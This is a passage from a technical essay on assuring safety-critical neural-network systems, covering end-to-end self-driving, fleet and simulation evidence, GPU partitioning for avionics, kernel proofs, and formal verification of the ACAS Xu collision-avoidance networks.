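Alex Kendall, the chief executive of the British company Wayve, adds a commercial reason in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve wants to sell one model that can drive many makers' cars in many countries, without detailed maps or a separate network for each use. Kendall said Wayve demonstrated a Nissan to journalists in Tokyo four months after first driving in the city. He recalled hundreds of meetings in which people objected that the approach was unsafe or impossible to interpret. He answers that tools for examining networks have improved, and that it is naive to expect to trace a complex machine's decision to one line of code.

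Elluswamy and Kendall both have products to promote, and their reasons concern how well a car drives more than how to prove it safe. Engineers could also make a conventional interface richer, for instance by sending the planner an uncertainty estimate with each position. But they would have to decide in advance which details matter, a step that end-to-end training avoids.

### How joint training removes the meaning of a signal

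Suppose perception reports the distance *z* to the nearest obstacle in metres, and the planner brakes when *z* is below 50. Now replace the signal with *u* = 3 − 0.1*z*, and let the planner brake when *u* is greater than −2:

| Distance to obstacle | Original signal *z* | New signal *u* | What both planners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 | 1 | Brake |
| 49 m | 49 | −1.9 | Brake |
| 50 m | 50 | −2 | Continue |
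| 80 m | 80 | −5 | Continue |

The two cars brake at the same moments, so a loss calculated from their driving is the same for both, and training does not favour either signal. But a guard that reads the signal as metres and brakes below 50 now brakes all the time, because *u* is never greater than 3.

Engineers would notice that fault on the first drive. In a more dangerous version, the signal is 100 − *z* and the planner brakes when the signal exceeds 50. The driving is again unchanged. An obstacle 10 metres away produces 90, so the guard lets the car continue, while an obstacle 90 metres away produces 10 and makes the guard brake. For obstacles within 100 metres, every value is a plausible distance, so a simple range check would accept it.

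The same thing can happen with any invertible change of signal, meaning one that a second calculation can undo. Let *f* be the perception stage, which turns an image *x* into a signal, and let *g* be the planner, which turns the signal into an action. If *T* is the change and *T*⁻¹ undoes it, the new perception stage computes *T*(*f*(*x*)) and the new planner applies *T*⁻¹ before doing what it did before:

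*g*(*T*⁻¹(*T*(*f*(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)) for every *x*

Because the actions match for every possible image, driving the car cannot reveal which signal it uses. Real networks pass hundreds or thousands of numbers between stages, and *T* can mix them so that no single number stands for distance. When the last step of perception and the first step of planning are both multiplications by weights, adjusting those weights can produce any invertible linear change. More complicated changes require stages flexible enough to compute them. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which favours some versions over others but does not specifically favour those that represent distance in metres.

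Partitioning offers no protection here, because the platform would deliver −5 intact, like any other number. Replacing one stage would be just as risky. If a better perception stage reported true distances, the planner would brake constantly, because every true distance is above its −2 threshold.

Developers can give the signal a fixed meaning by adding a second term to the loss, such as

*L* = *L*<sub>driving</sub> + *λ*(*z* − *d*)²

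where *d* is the measured distance and *λ* sets the weight of the new term. A signal of −5 for an obstacle 80 metres away is now wrong by 85 and incurs a large penalty. The training is then no longer purely end to end, because someone has again decided what the signal should mean. The meaning is also only as reliable as the network's accuracy on new images.

Another option is to leave the signal unchanged and learn to translate it. Elluswamy said that engineers can attach probes to Tesla's network, and that the network can reconstruct the scene around the car in three dimensions. In the first example, a probe would need to learn only that *z* = 30 − 10*u*. But joint training may produce signals that nobody can translate back. The planner only has to distinguish obstacles closer than 50 metres from those farther away, so a signal of 1 for "near" and 0 for "far" would produce the same driving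 but lose the distance. Even a good translation shows only what information the signal contains, not how the planner uses it.

Signals at the outer edge of the system keep their meaning. The steering motor determines what a steering command does, however the network produced it, so a guard can still check the commands or the planned path. The changed-signal argument counts against contracts between jointly trained stages, but not against a contract for the network as a whole.

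### Accidents in which no part fails

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting. She argues that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as specified.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors probably produced a brief false signal. The software registered this as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The designers knew the legs could produce such signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. Separate certificates for the legs and the software could both have been correct.

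Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, see a similar pattern in aviation. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft that resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They instead trace the failures to flaws in the requirements, or in the analysis and organisations behind them. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

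This history is a good reason to test complete cars in real traffic, which can expose hazards that nobody wrote down, but a weaker reason to treat the network as a sealed box. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, which the Air Force researchers applied to their formation-flying network, works out which commands from each controller in a system could be unsafe. Engineers then constrain each part according to its role in the whole. The network is also only one part of what Leveson calls the system, which includes the road, the passengers, and the people who maintain the car and update its software.

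### What road miles can show

Kendall accepts that developers cannot just add data and hope the errors disappear. He wants an architecture that supports a "robust behavioral safety case", which would be based mainly on what the car does. The most direct evidence for that is the record of cars on the road.

Elluswamy said that, over billions of miles, Teslas using the company's self-driving software went at least twice as far between collisions as Teslas driven manually, both on and off the highway. But the figure measures drivers and software together, because people supervised most of those miles, could take over before a collision, and chose when to switch the software on. Tesla had removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, only shortly before the talk.

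This difficulty doesn't arise with Waymo's record, because its cars have no driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, after well over 100 million miles. By August 2026 the total had passed 200 million miles, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

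Waymo nevertheless rejects purely end-to-end driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. This is the judgement of a competitor with an interest in defending its lead. Waymo's record supports using whole-system statistics, but not the claim that a system trained end to end can be safe enough on its own.

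The rate of fatal accidents is much harder to measure because they are rare. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, starts from a target of at most one death per 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours of driving, about ten times better than human drivers. As with the landing network, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three times as many hours without a fatal accident, or 30 million to 300 million hours. A thousand test cars driving ten hours a day would need 8 to 80 years. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 200 million miles come to about 10 million hours, a third of the lowest requirement.

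A large fleet of customers' cars could accumulate driving hours much faster. Elluswamy estimated that Tesla's fleet produces about 500 years of driving data every day, or 4.4 million hours. If all those cars drove themselves, without help and with the same software, they would cover 30 million hours in a week and 300 million in about ten weeks. The public would bear the risk while the evidence came in, and after a major change to the software, it would be unclear how much of the old record still counted.

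Aircraft makers cannot collect evidence at this rate. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour would take three billion hours without one. Operating statistics are therefore a much better substitute for knowledge of the parts in cars than in airliners.

An average can also hide who is at risk. Topan and colleagues cite Philip Koopman's example of a car that has fewer accidents than human drivers overall, but whose accidents mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. They call this risk transfer and want developers to rule it out as well as meet the overall target.

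### What simulation adds

Developers use simulation to cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. NVIDIA's engineers reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D, then may change the car's speed as it approaches a junction, delay a crossing vehicle, or add a parked van that blocks the view. Other tools add rain, snow or wildfire smoke.

Tesla trains a second network to generate the images that the car's eight cameras would record after each steering or braking action. The driving network responds to those images with its next action, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can use this simulation to check whether a new version of the driving network would avoid an old mistake. In one case, a Tesla drove too close to a person walking a dog, and the human driver intervened. In the simulated replay, a newer network steered away.

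The replay also shows the weakness of this evidence. The simulator left out a stop sign that was in the original scene. Elluswamy considered this unimportant because the test concerned the pedestrian, but in another test a missing stop sign could change the outcome. Engineers have to know which details matter before they can trust the result, and with an opaque driving network they may not know.

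Topan and colleagues propose to measure such gaps. Engineers rerun a recorded drive in simulation with the same vehicle and software, and treat any difference from what happened on the road as a lack of realism in the simulator. An altered scene has no real drive to compare with, so engineers have to assume that the simulator is about as accurate there as it is for recorded drives.

Road data and simulation together can provide reasonable evidence about more frequent failures. One of NVIDIA's sample targets allows one serious traffic conflict at unprotected junctions in 20,000 hours of driving. Showing that a system meets this target requires about 60,000 hours without such a conflict, though engineers can reduce the work by simulating only the parts that involve junctions. The hours must also reflect where customers drive, because data mostly from highways cannot support a claim about city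 junctions.

### The objection to black-box testing

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* for a conference on safety frameworks for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers of these models also evaluate them as a whole. They try random inputs, check whether small changes disrupt the model's behaviour, and use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods provide "very low confidence", because nobody understands the models well enough to know how the results apply to untested cases.

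They lack a theory that leads "from something measured to something useful". Aviation engineers have one for some of their tests. For example, if requirements-based tests exercise every decision in a program, the engineers can infer that the program contains no unreachable code. A red team that makes 10,000 attempts and finds nothing has no comparable way to work out what the next user might find.

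Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer arguments that a failure is impossible to arguments that it is improbable. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is far more convincing than an estimate that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to explode. They see no such argument for a learned model, and they compare correcting a model's faults by further training to a fox guarding the henhouse. They recommend guards and diversity, as they do for other learned components.

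Bloomfield and Rushby also object that a general-purpose model has no definite setting of use. Safety engineers normally begin by listing what could go wrong in a particular environment, but the model's developer does not know whether a customer will use it in a chemical plant or a classroom. They suggest studying a set of representative uses in detail.

The makers of self-driving cars have a better answer to these objections than the developers of general-purpose models. A car has a known job in a known setting, so its engineers can list the hazards. Data from service come from the same traffic in which the car will continue to operate, so they need no theory to connect one setting with another, as laboratory tests do. They also include the unforeseen interactions that Leveson warns about. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that mistaken requirements have caused the accidents of modern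 aircraft, and a guard built to mistaken requirements would not help either.

But the answer works only if conditions stay much the same and failures are frequent enough to count. It is weak for a new version with no record, and weaker still where a single failure would be intolerable. It also gives little support to general-purpose models, because users keep finding new tasks for them and sometimes try to make them misbehave.

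### Cars with two driving systems

Some companies combine an end-to-end network with a more conventional system. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that such hybrids often "get the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. The best-documented example is NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which NVIDIA described in early 2026 as an end-to-end system for core driving with a "parallel classical safety stack". NVIDIA says the new Mercedes S-Class has a similar design.

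A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows how the two work together. The end-to-end model proposes a path. A separate modular system, with its own perception, prediction and planning, prepares a fallback path. Safety guardrails then determine whether the car follows the end-to-end plan, once it has been validated, or the fallback.

The company's reasons are close to those of a conventional safety engineer. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the design should help car makers deliver systems that are "predictable, verifiable and resilient". NVIDIA's safety report argues for end-to-end driving but also calls for guardrails and good estimates of uncertainty. Waymo's 2025 post describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks the paths its model proposes. Thirumalai told Axios that caution is needed because even the best models hallucinate, and a car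 on the road cannot reload and try again.

These companies concede that good average driving does not justify relying on the learned system alone. They have in effect returned to the Simplex architecture, with the end-to-end network as the complex controller and the conventional system as the backup. They do not need to interpret the network's internal signals, because the check applies to the planned path, which both systems express in the same terms. The design does not imply that engineers could certify the stages inside the network separately.

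The second system, though called "classical", may still use machine learning. NVIDIA describes it as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", but the company's safety report describes perception software that combines deep learning with traditional signal processing. If the safety stack's perception works this way, the stack is a second learned system with clearer interfaces, and the safety case also has to show that the two systems will not make the same mistake.

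The CLA's strong safety rating does not show how much the second system contributes. Euro NCAP, the European testing organisation that named the car its best performer of 2025, assesses crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, not the two driving systems separately. The CLA's system also only assists a driver, who must supervise it and is the final safeguard.

Elluswamy's puddle example again raises the problem of a guard that depends on perception. If the guard rejected every path across the centre line, it would block a sensible detour into an empty lane. To allow the detour, it would have to determine whether the lane was empty.

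## Does isolation hold on the hardware that runs neural networks?

A guard or fallback system is of little use if the network it backs up can slow it down. A memory table and a timer largely prevented this on the single processors that Rushby described in 1999, because only one partition ran at a time. Neural networks usually need hardware that runs several programs at once, and these programs share components that neither the table nor the timer controls.

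### When partitions run at the same moment

A multicore processor has several processing units, called cores, on one chip. Each core can run a different partition, but the cores usually share a cache, a bus and the main memory. Suppose a guard runs on one core and a network's software on another, each with its own area of memory. The network's software reads so much image data that it pushes the guard's data out of the shared cache. The guard must then fetch its data from main memory again, and its requests queue with the network's. The memory management unit does not detect this interference, because neither program has accessed the other's memory.

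The delays can be large. Suppose the guard needs 1 millisecond (ms) for its calculations and makes 10,000 fetches from main memory, each taking 100 nanoseconds. Running alone, it finishes in 2 ms. If three other cores each have a request served before every one of the guard's, a fetch takes 400 nanoseconds and the guard needs 5 ms. A 3 ms window would leave ample time in tests with the other cores idle, but would be too short under this contention.

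This violates the Collins formulation, which requires software in one partition to run at the same speed whatever the software in other partitions does. In a study for the FAA, *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns*, Andersson, Chaki and de Niz (2019) conclude that delays from hardware shared across cores defeat current isolation techniques. Aircraft makers cannot easily avoid the problem, because many chip vendors no longer sell single-core processors.

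The Certification Authorities Software Team responded in 2016 with a position paper, CAST-32A. EASA turned it into formal guidance as AMC 20-193 in 2022, and the FAA did the same with AC 20-193 in 2024. Developers have to identify how cores can interfere with one another, then prevent the interference or show that its effects are acceptable. If they can demonstrate robust partitioning of both resources and time, they may test each application separately and measure its worst-case running time separately. Otherwise, when they test software that is still exposed to interference, they have to keep all the other applications running.

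The guidance therefore still allows the argument for separate certification but requires the developer to prove its first premise on each platform. Engineers can divide the cache between partitions, limit how often each core may access memory, or leave some cores idle while a critical application runs. Each of these methods sacrifices some of the speed that made the processor attractive.

### Why graphics processors are harder

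Most of a neural network's work is multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor, or GPU, can do thousands of them at once. A program on the main processor prepares a piece of work, such as one layer of the network, puts it in a queue for the GPU, and waits for the result.

When a program's window ends, the kernel's timer can suspend the program, but the work it has already sent to the GPU continues. Designers of real-time systems usually assume that this work runs to completion, although NVIDIA's GPUs can switch between programs, typically giving each a turn of about 2 ms. The GPU schedules these turns independently of the aircraft's configuration tables. If another program starts using the GPU, each of the others waits longer for its next turn.

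In *Profile-driven memory bandwidth management for accelerators and CPUs in QoS-enabled platforms*, Sohal, Tabish and colleagues (2022) describe main memory as a bottleneck for both processors and accelerators (chips specialised for heavy calculation, such as GPUs). A network can therefore also delay a guard that never uses the GPU, if both use the same memory.

Engineers also know too little about how these chips work. NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs schedule tasks, so researchers have to infer the rules from experiments, patents and fragments of open code. An evaluator can't rule out interference through a mechanism that nobody outside the company has described.

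### A 30 ms computation in a 10 ms slot

Suppose a network and a vision-based guard take turns on one computer in 10 ms slots. The network needs the GPU for 30 ms per image, and the guard needs it for 4 ms. The GPU finishes each piece of work before starting another, and the network's software submits the whole computation at the start.

| Time | Whose slot | What the GPU does | What happens to the guard |
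|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 ms | Network | Runs the network | Waits for its slot |
| 10–20 ms | Guard | Still runs the network | Requests the GPU and gets nothing |
| 20–30 ms | Network | Finishes the network | Waits for its slot |
| 30–40 ms | Guard | Runs the guard's work for 4 ms | Gets its result at 34 ms |

The guard should have received its result at 14 ms but received it 20 ms late. The timer worked correctly throughout, and no program accessed another's memory.

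Engineers could lengthen the network's slot to 30 ms, but the guard would wait that long between its own slots. They could also divide the computation into shorter pieces, since a network runs layer by layer. Suppose they divided it into ten pieces of at most 3 ms each, and the software started a piece only if at least 3 ms of the slot remained. Three pieces would fit into each slot with 1 ms left over, so the network would run nine pieces in the slots starting at 0, 20 and 40 ms, and the last piece from 60 to 63 ms. The guard would always get the GPU on time, but the network's answer would take 63 ms instead of 30.

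This works only if no piece can take longer than 3 ms. Engineers who do not know how the GPU works must estimate that limit from measurements.

### The North Carolina project

In 2020, Anderson, Smith and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman proposed to study whether AI workloads in avionics could be partitioned in time and space (*Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems*). The solution had to give certifiers high confidence that the system would meet its deadlines and had to use the hardware efficiently. The FAA had approved GPUs for displays, but the team wanted to use them for planning and control.

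The proposal covered timing and set aside most other questions of correctness. It also warned that the trend in AI research towards combining functions could make certification harder, a difficulty that end-to-end driving presents. The team planned to start with AMD's GPUs because their software is open, and argued that a design cannot be truly safe if it depends on hardware whose behaviour is unknowable. But much of the later work used NVIDIA's chips, which dominate the market.

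The first major result was *TimeWall* (Amert, Tong and colleagues, 2021), a scheduling framework built on a research version of Linux. It gives each component fixed slots on certain cores and on the GPU, and holds back any GPU work that might not finish before the slot ends. The team call the final stretch of a slot, when a given piece of work is not allowed to start, that work's forbidden zone.

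To find out how long these zones had to be, they timed a conventional pedestrian-detection program on 25,000 video frames. One of its operations never took more than 27 microseconds on the GPU, yet the program sometimes waited as long as 1,393 microseconds for it. The researchers first suspected interrupts, then power-saving features, before tracing the delays to NVIDIA's software library. Because the library is closed-source, they could not find the cause within it, and they warned that there might be other delays they had not observed.

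They therefore gave each operation a time budget and had the program abandon a frame if any operation exceeded it. Each budget was long enough for 99.95 per cent of the measured times. A frame needs 78 operations, so if overruns are independent, the chance of losing a frame is

1 − 0.9995⁷⁸ ≈ 3.8 per cent

Increasing the budgets by a tenth reduced the measured loss to 1.6 per cent of frames. At 25 frames a second, this is still about one lost frame every 2.5 seconds, which the component that uses the results has to tolerate.

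In return, other tasks had little effect on the program's performance. Its average response time was 14.8 ms when it ran alone and 14.6 ms alongside tasks designed to disrupt it. Out of 75,000 frames, it lost 1,212 when alone and 1,238 alongside the disruptive tasks. Its longest response was 19.4 ms with the full framework, compared with 42.9 ms when the programs only took turns using the GPU.

TimeWall does not fully meet the isolation premise because it relies on each program to request permission before using the GPU. Amert and colleagues acknowledge that nothing enforces this. A faulty program could skip the request and overrun its time slot, whereas in an aircraft the maintenance log cannot extend its slot even if its code is completely wrong.

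### Dividing one GPU between programs

Giving the whole GPU to one component at a time also wastes much of it. In one test, an object-detection network used only 40 per cent of a GPU's processing units on average. The alternative is to give each component its own share of the processing units so that the components can run at the same time.

Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs* (2023), found a way to do this on NVIDIA chips made since 2013. The data that describe each piece of GPU work include a little-known field that can bar it from chosen groups of cores. The researchers intercepted the data on their way to the GPU and filled in the field. They then measured how long the object-detection network took per image, over 10,000 images, in different company:

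| What else used the same cores | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 ms | 53 ms |
| A second copy of the network | 40 ms | 69 ms |
| A malfunctioning copy that created extra work | 82 ms | 111 ms |
| Nothing, with the malfunctioning copy confined to the other half | 45 ms | 157 ms |

With partitioning, the network took 45 ms on average despite the malfunction, close to the 40 ms it needed when it shared the cores with a healthy copy. But the longest time rose to 157 ms, and certification depends on the longest time. About 7 per cent of the runs were extreme outliers, which Bakita and Anderson tentatively attribute to NVIDIA's software rather than to the partitioning. Even if they are right, a guard that needs an answer within 100 ms would sometimes miss its deadline.

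They also found that one partition could block another through the hardware that hands out work. On one of their GPUs, this hardware had room for only 32 pieces of work at a time. When high-priority work from one partition filled all 32 places, the other partition could start nothing new, even though it had its own cores. Now that the limit is known, designers can avoid the problem by limiting the number of pieces or forbidding priorities.

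Two years later, Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, compared NVIDIA's own methods of sharing with a new tool, nvtaskset:

| Method | How it divides the GPU | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service | Limits the percentage of the GPU each program may use | Two programs limited to 50 per cent can end up on the same half; a crash in one can crash the others |
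| Multi-Instance GPU | Gives each program separate hardware, including memory | Only on top data-centre chips; a few fixed sizes; some cores become unusable |
| nvtaskset | Assigns each program to particular groups of cores | Crashes can still spread; no explicit division of main memory |

The first drawback matters because earlier experiments showed that programs sharing a group of cores can run up to 100 times slower. Multi-Instance GPU avoids this but disables 9 per cent of the cores on NVIDIA's A100 chip, and between 6 and 15 per cent of the newer H100's capacity. The new tool did not measurably delay the start of GPU work. It protected a large calculation better than NVIDIA's separate hardware did when the other program mainly computed, but less well when the other program mainly used memory.

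The shared crashes are a more basic obstacle in aviation. Safety standards expect fault isolation as well as spatial and temporal isolation, according to *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022). With nvtaskset, a network that reads outside its GPU memory may not alter the guard's data, but it can still stop the guard from running.

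### What interference does to a drone

The effects of interference on safety are easier to see in a complete system. In *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots*, Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone that flies fast through a forest, using a neural network to turn depth images into possible paths. On the same GPU, they ran between one and ten additional copies of the network, each 15 times a second, to represent less important tasks. They simulated about an hour of flight for each number of copies, first with ordinary Linux scheduling and then with TimeWall.

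Under ordinary scheduling, the drone hit trees more often as the number of copies grew, because its decisions came too late. With TimeWall, the crash rate stayed roughly level. But when there were few extra copies, the drone crashed slightly more often with TimeWall than without it, because its reserved slots gave it less time on the hardware.

This supports the premise of local change, but only for timing. If the flight software keeps its slots, a developer can add an inspection task without remeasuring the flight software's timing. However, the drone flew only in simulation, and its software ran on a workstation rather than a flight computer. The programs also followed TimeWall's rules, so the experiment did not test what happens when one breaks them.

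In a one-page summary of the project's results, which has the same title as the proposal, Anderson, Smith and colleagues (2024) still described keeping components independent under complex workloads on such hardware as an unsolved problem. The answer to the project's question was therefore a qualified yes. The researchers found workable ways to partition time and cores, but none yet that hold against every fault in a component.

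Much other research on sharing GPUs has different aims. *ECLIP* (2025), which divides server GPUs between networks, reports average gains of 13 per cent in throughput and 25 per cent in energy efficiency. These gains help a data centre, but they don't limit how long the slowest run can take. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of research on systems that must meet deadlines.

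### What proofs about kernels cover

Partitioning also depends on the operating system's kernel, for which engineers have mathematical proofs, a stronger form of evidence than measurements. The seL4 kernel has roughly 10,000 lines of code, few enough for its developers in Australia to prove in 2009 that its C code matches its specification. Later proofs extended this result to the compiled program. They also showed that a correctly configured seL4 prevents one partition from altering another's memory without permission and enforces a form of noninterference, meaning that one partition cannot pass information to another without permission.

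The kernel proofs assume that the processor and its memory management unit work as their manuals describe, and that the start-up code is correct. They also assume that devices that write directly to memory are switched off, or restricted by means that the proofs do not cover. A GPU is such a device, and it also has its own scheduler. Proving the kernel correct therefore establishes little about what happens once a network's work reaches the GPU.

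These proofs also do not cover how long the kernel's operations take, and their model leaves out the effects of caches on speed. Researchers have analysed seL4's worst-case running times separately. They have also designed mechanisms, called time protection, that clear each core's private caches when the kernel switches partitions, divide the shared caches, and make every switch take the same time.

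Time protection comes from security. Cesarano and colleagues explain that a secure system must prevent a partition from detecting whether another is using a resource, since a program could send secret messages by varying its use. Safety requires only that one partition cannot make the resource unavailable to another. A guard may run a little faster when the network is idle, as long as it never runs too slowly. But clearing caches between turns does not help when two cores compete for main memory at the same moment, so a safety case for a multicore platform also needs a limit on that competition.

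Few platforms have formally verified isolation. Andersson and colleagues called the lack of verified software for separating virtual machines a missed opportunity. Cesarano and colleagues note that formal proof is expensive and that standards require it only at high levels of assurance.

### What engineering can fix

The simplest way to prevent interference is to give each component its own GPU. In *Predictable GPU Sharing in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, Ali, Tong and colleagues (2024) accept that this would largely solve the problem, but they reject it because it adds weight, cost and power consumption and leaves much of the hardware idle. Their proposed method instead fits each piece of work to whichever cores are free, and it cut the longest waits for the GPU by up to half.

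For a single critical network, the extra hardware may be worth its cost. A guard that checks a drone's position doesn't need a GPU. It can run on a small conventional processor with its own memory and read the network's commands through a one-way connection. The network, which is the hardest component to contain, then has its own hardware, as in the federated architecture, while the other functions continue to share a platform. Because the network can delay only itself, the safety case no longer depends on how NVIDIA's GPUs schedule work.

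When components must share hardware, fixed budgets can limit how long each uses the GPU and how much memory traffic it creates. The platform has to enforce these budgets, and designers must decide what the aircraft does when the network runs out of time, such as reusing the previous answer or switching to its backup.

Secrecy about the hardware is a harder problem for an aircraft maker, though not a permanent one. A chip maker could publish how its GPUs schedule work, or build a GPU whose partitions follow a fixed timetable. Until then, engineers can't be sure they have measured a GPU's longest delay, however long they test it.

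Even a network with its own processor, memory and power supply can still give the rest of the aircraft a wrong answer.

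## Can a learned component be given a contract that can be checked?

Designers who connect anything to a network's output need a contract that states what they can count on. Engineers have to write that contract and then show that the network satisfies it. They have done both for some small networks with a few numerical inputs. For networks that interpret images, the tools for checking a contract have improved a great deal, but writing the contract remains an unsolved problem.

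### A collision-avoidance system with five inputs

ACAS Xu steers uncrewed aircraft away from other aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size raised concerns about the limited memory of certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early prototype with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

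The aircraft uses one network at a time, depending on the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine possible values). Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

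Contracts for such a network are fairly easy to write. Every input has a unit and a range, the table supplies a reference answer, and engineers can express their requirements as inequalities. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One of them requires a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which they defined as follows:

- The other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
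- It lies within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the first aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians (about 178 degrees).
- The first aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.

For every input that meets these conditions, "no turn" must not have the lowest score. Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many such inputs. The paper's program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for the whole region.

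The difficulty comes from the neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. If engineers knew which sums were positive, the network would reduce to linear equations that the standard simplex method could solve. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of positive and non-positive sums.

Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It starts with a trial solution in which some neurons' outputs don't match their inputs, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. It also uses limits on the inputs to rule cases out. If *x* lies between 1 and 2, for example, a neuron that computes max(0, *x*) is always on and one that computes max(0, −*x*) is always off, so neither needs splitting. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons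 often settled all the others.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "no turn" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| "No turn" never has the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
| The network always advises a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
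| The network gives consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | Four proved, one violated, one without an answer in time |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The other violation was a real error, in which a network's advice contradicted the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

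The proofs for the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex also rounds its numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that the errors never affected a result, which would matter to a certifier.

### From single answers to whole encounters

Two aircraft can still collide even if the network satisfies the head-on property. At the speeds in the property, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude and 1,800 feet apart, they have less than a second before they collide. Even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the first aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, which is too little to prevent the collision.

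To show that aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position changes the next advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by working backwards from every situation in which two aircraft at the same altitude are within 500 feet of each other. For each, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this second by second. If every backward path runs out of possible earlier positions, no collision is possible. If a path leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it describes a collision that the system fails to prevent.

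Bak and Tran kept the number of situations finite by rounding positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. If this rounded system was unsafe, they used finer steps until they either proved it safe or found a collision that also occurred with the original networks.

They found such collisions even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the first aircraft responded at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. With tighter limits on the first aircraft's speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The proof would apply to a real aircraft only if its software did the same rounding and the aircraft moved as the equations predict.

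These results concern an early prototype and do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. But they do show that proving every property on a sensible list may not establish the guarantee that the rest of the aircraft needs. The missing guarantee was easy to state here because everyone agrees on what a collision is and physics describes how aircraft move.

### What verification tools can handle now

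Verification has advanced rapidly since Reluplex. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Tools now settle many of the ACAS Xu problems in a few seconds.

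The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winner settled all 18 problems about it. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby had two objections to relying on formal verification for systems such as self-driving cars: it could not handle networks of the necessary size, and those networks lacked formal specifications. The first objection is now weaker, but the second still stands, as a closer look at the competition's problems shows:

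| Network | What the tools had to prove or disprove | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maintenance (Collins Aerospace) | The predicted remaining life of a part stays within limits, or changes in the right direction | 100% |
| VGG-16 | The label stays the same when selected pixels change slightly | 100% |
| Indoor object recognition | The label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm | 99% |
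| Simplified object detector | The network still finds the object after small changes to the image | 92% |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | The label stays the same when every pixel may change slightly | 63% |

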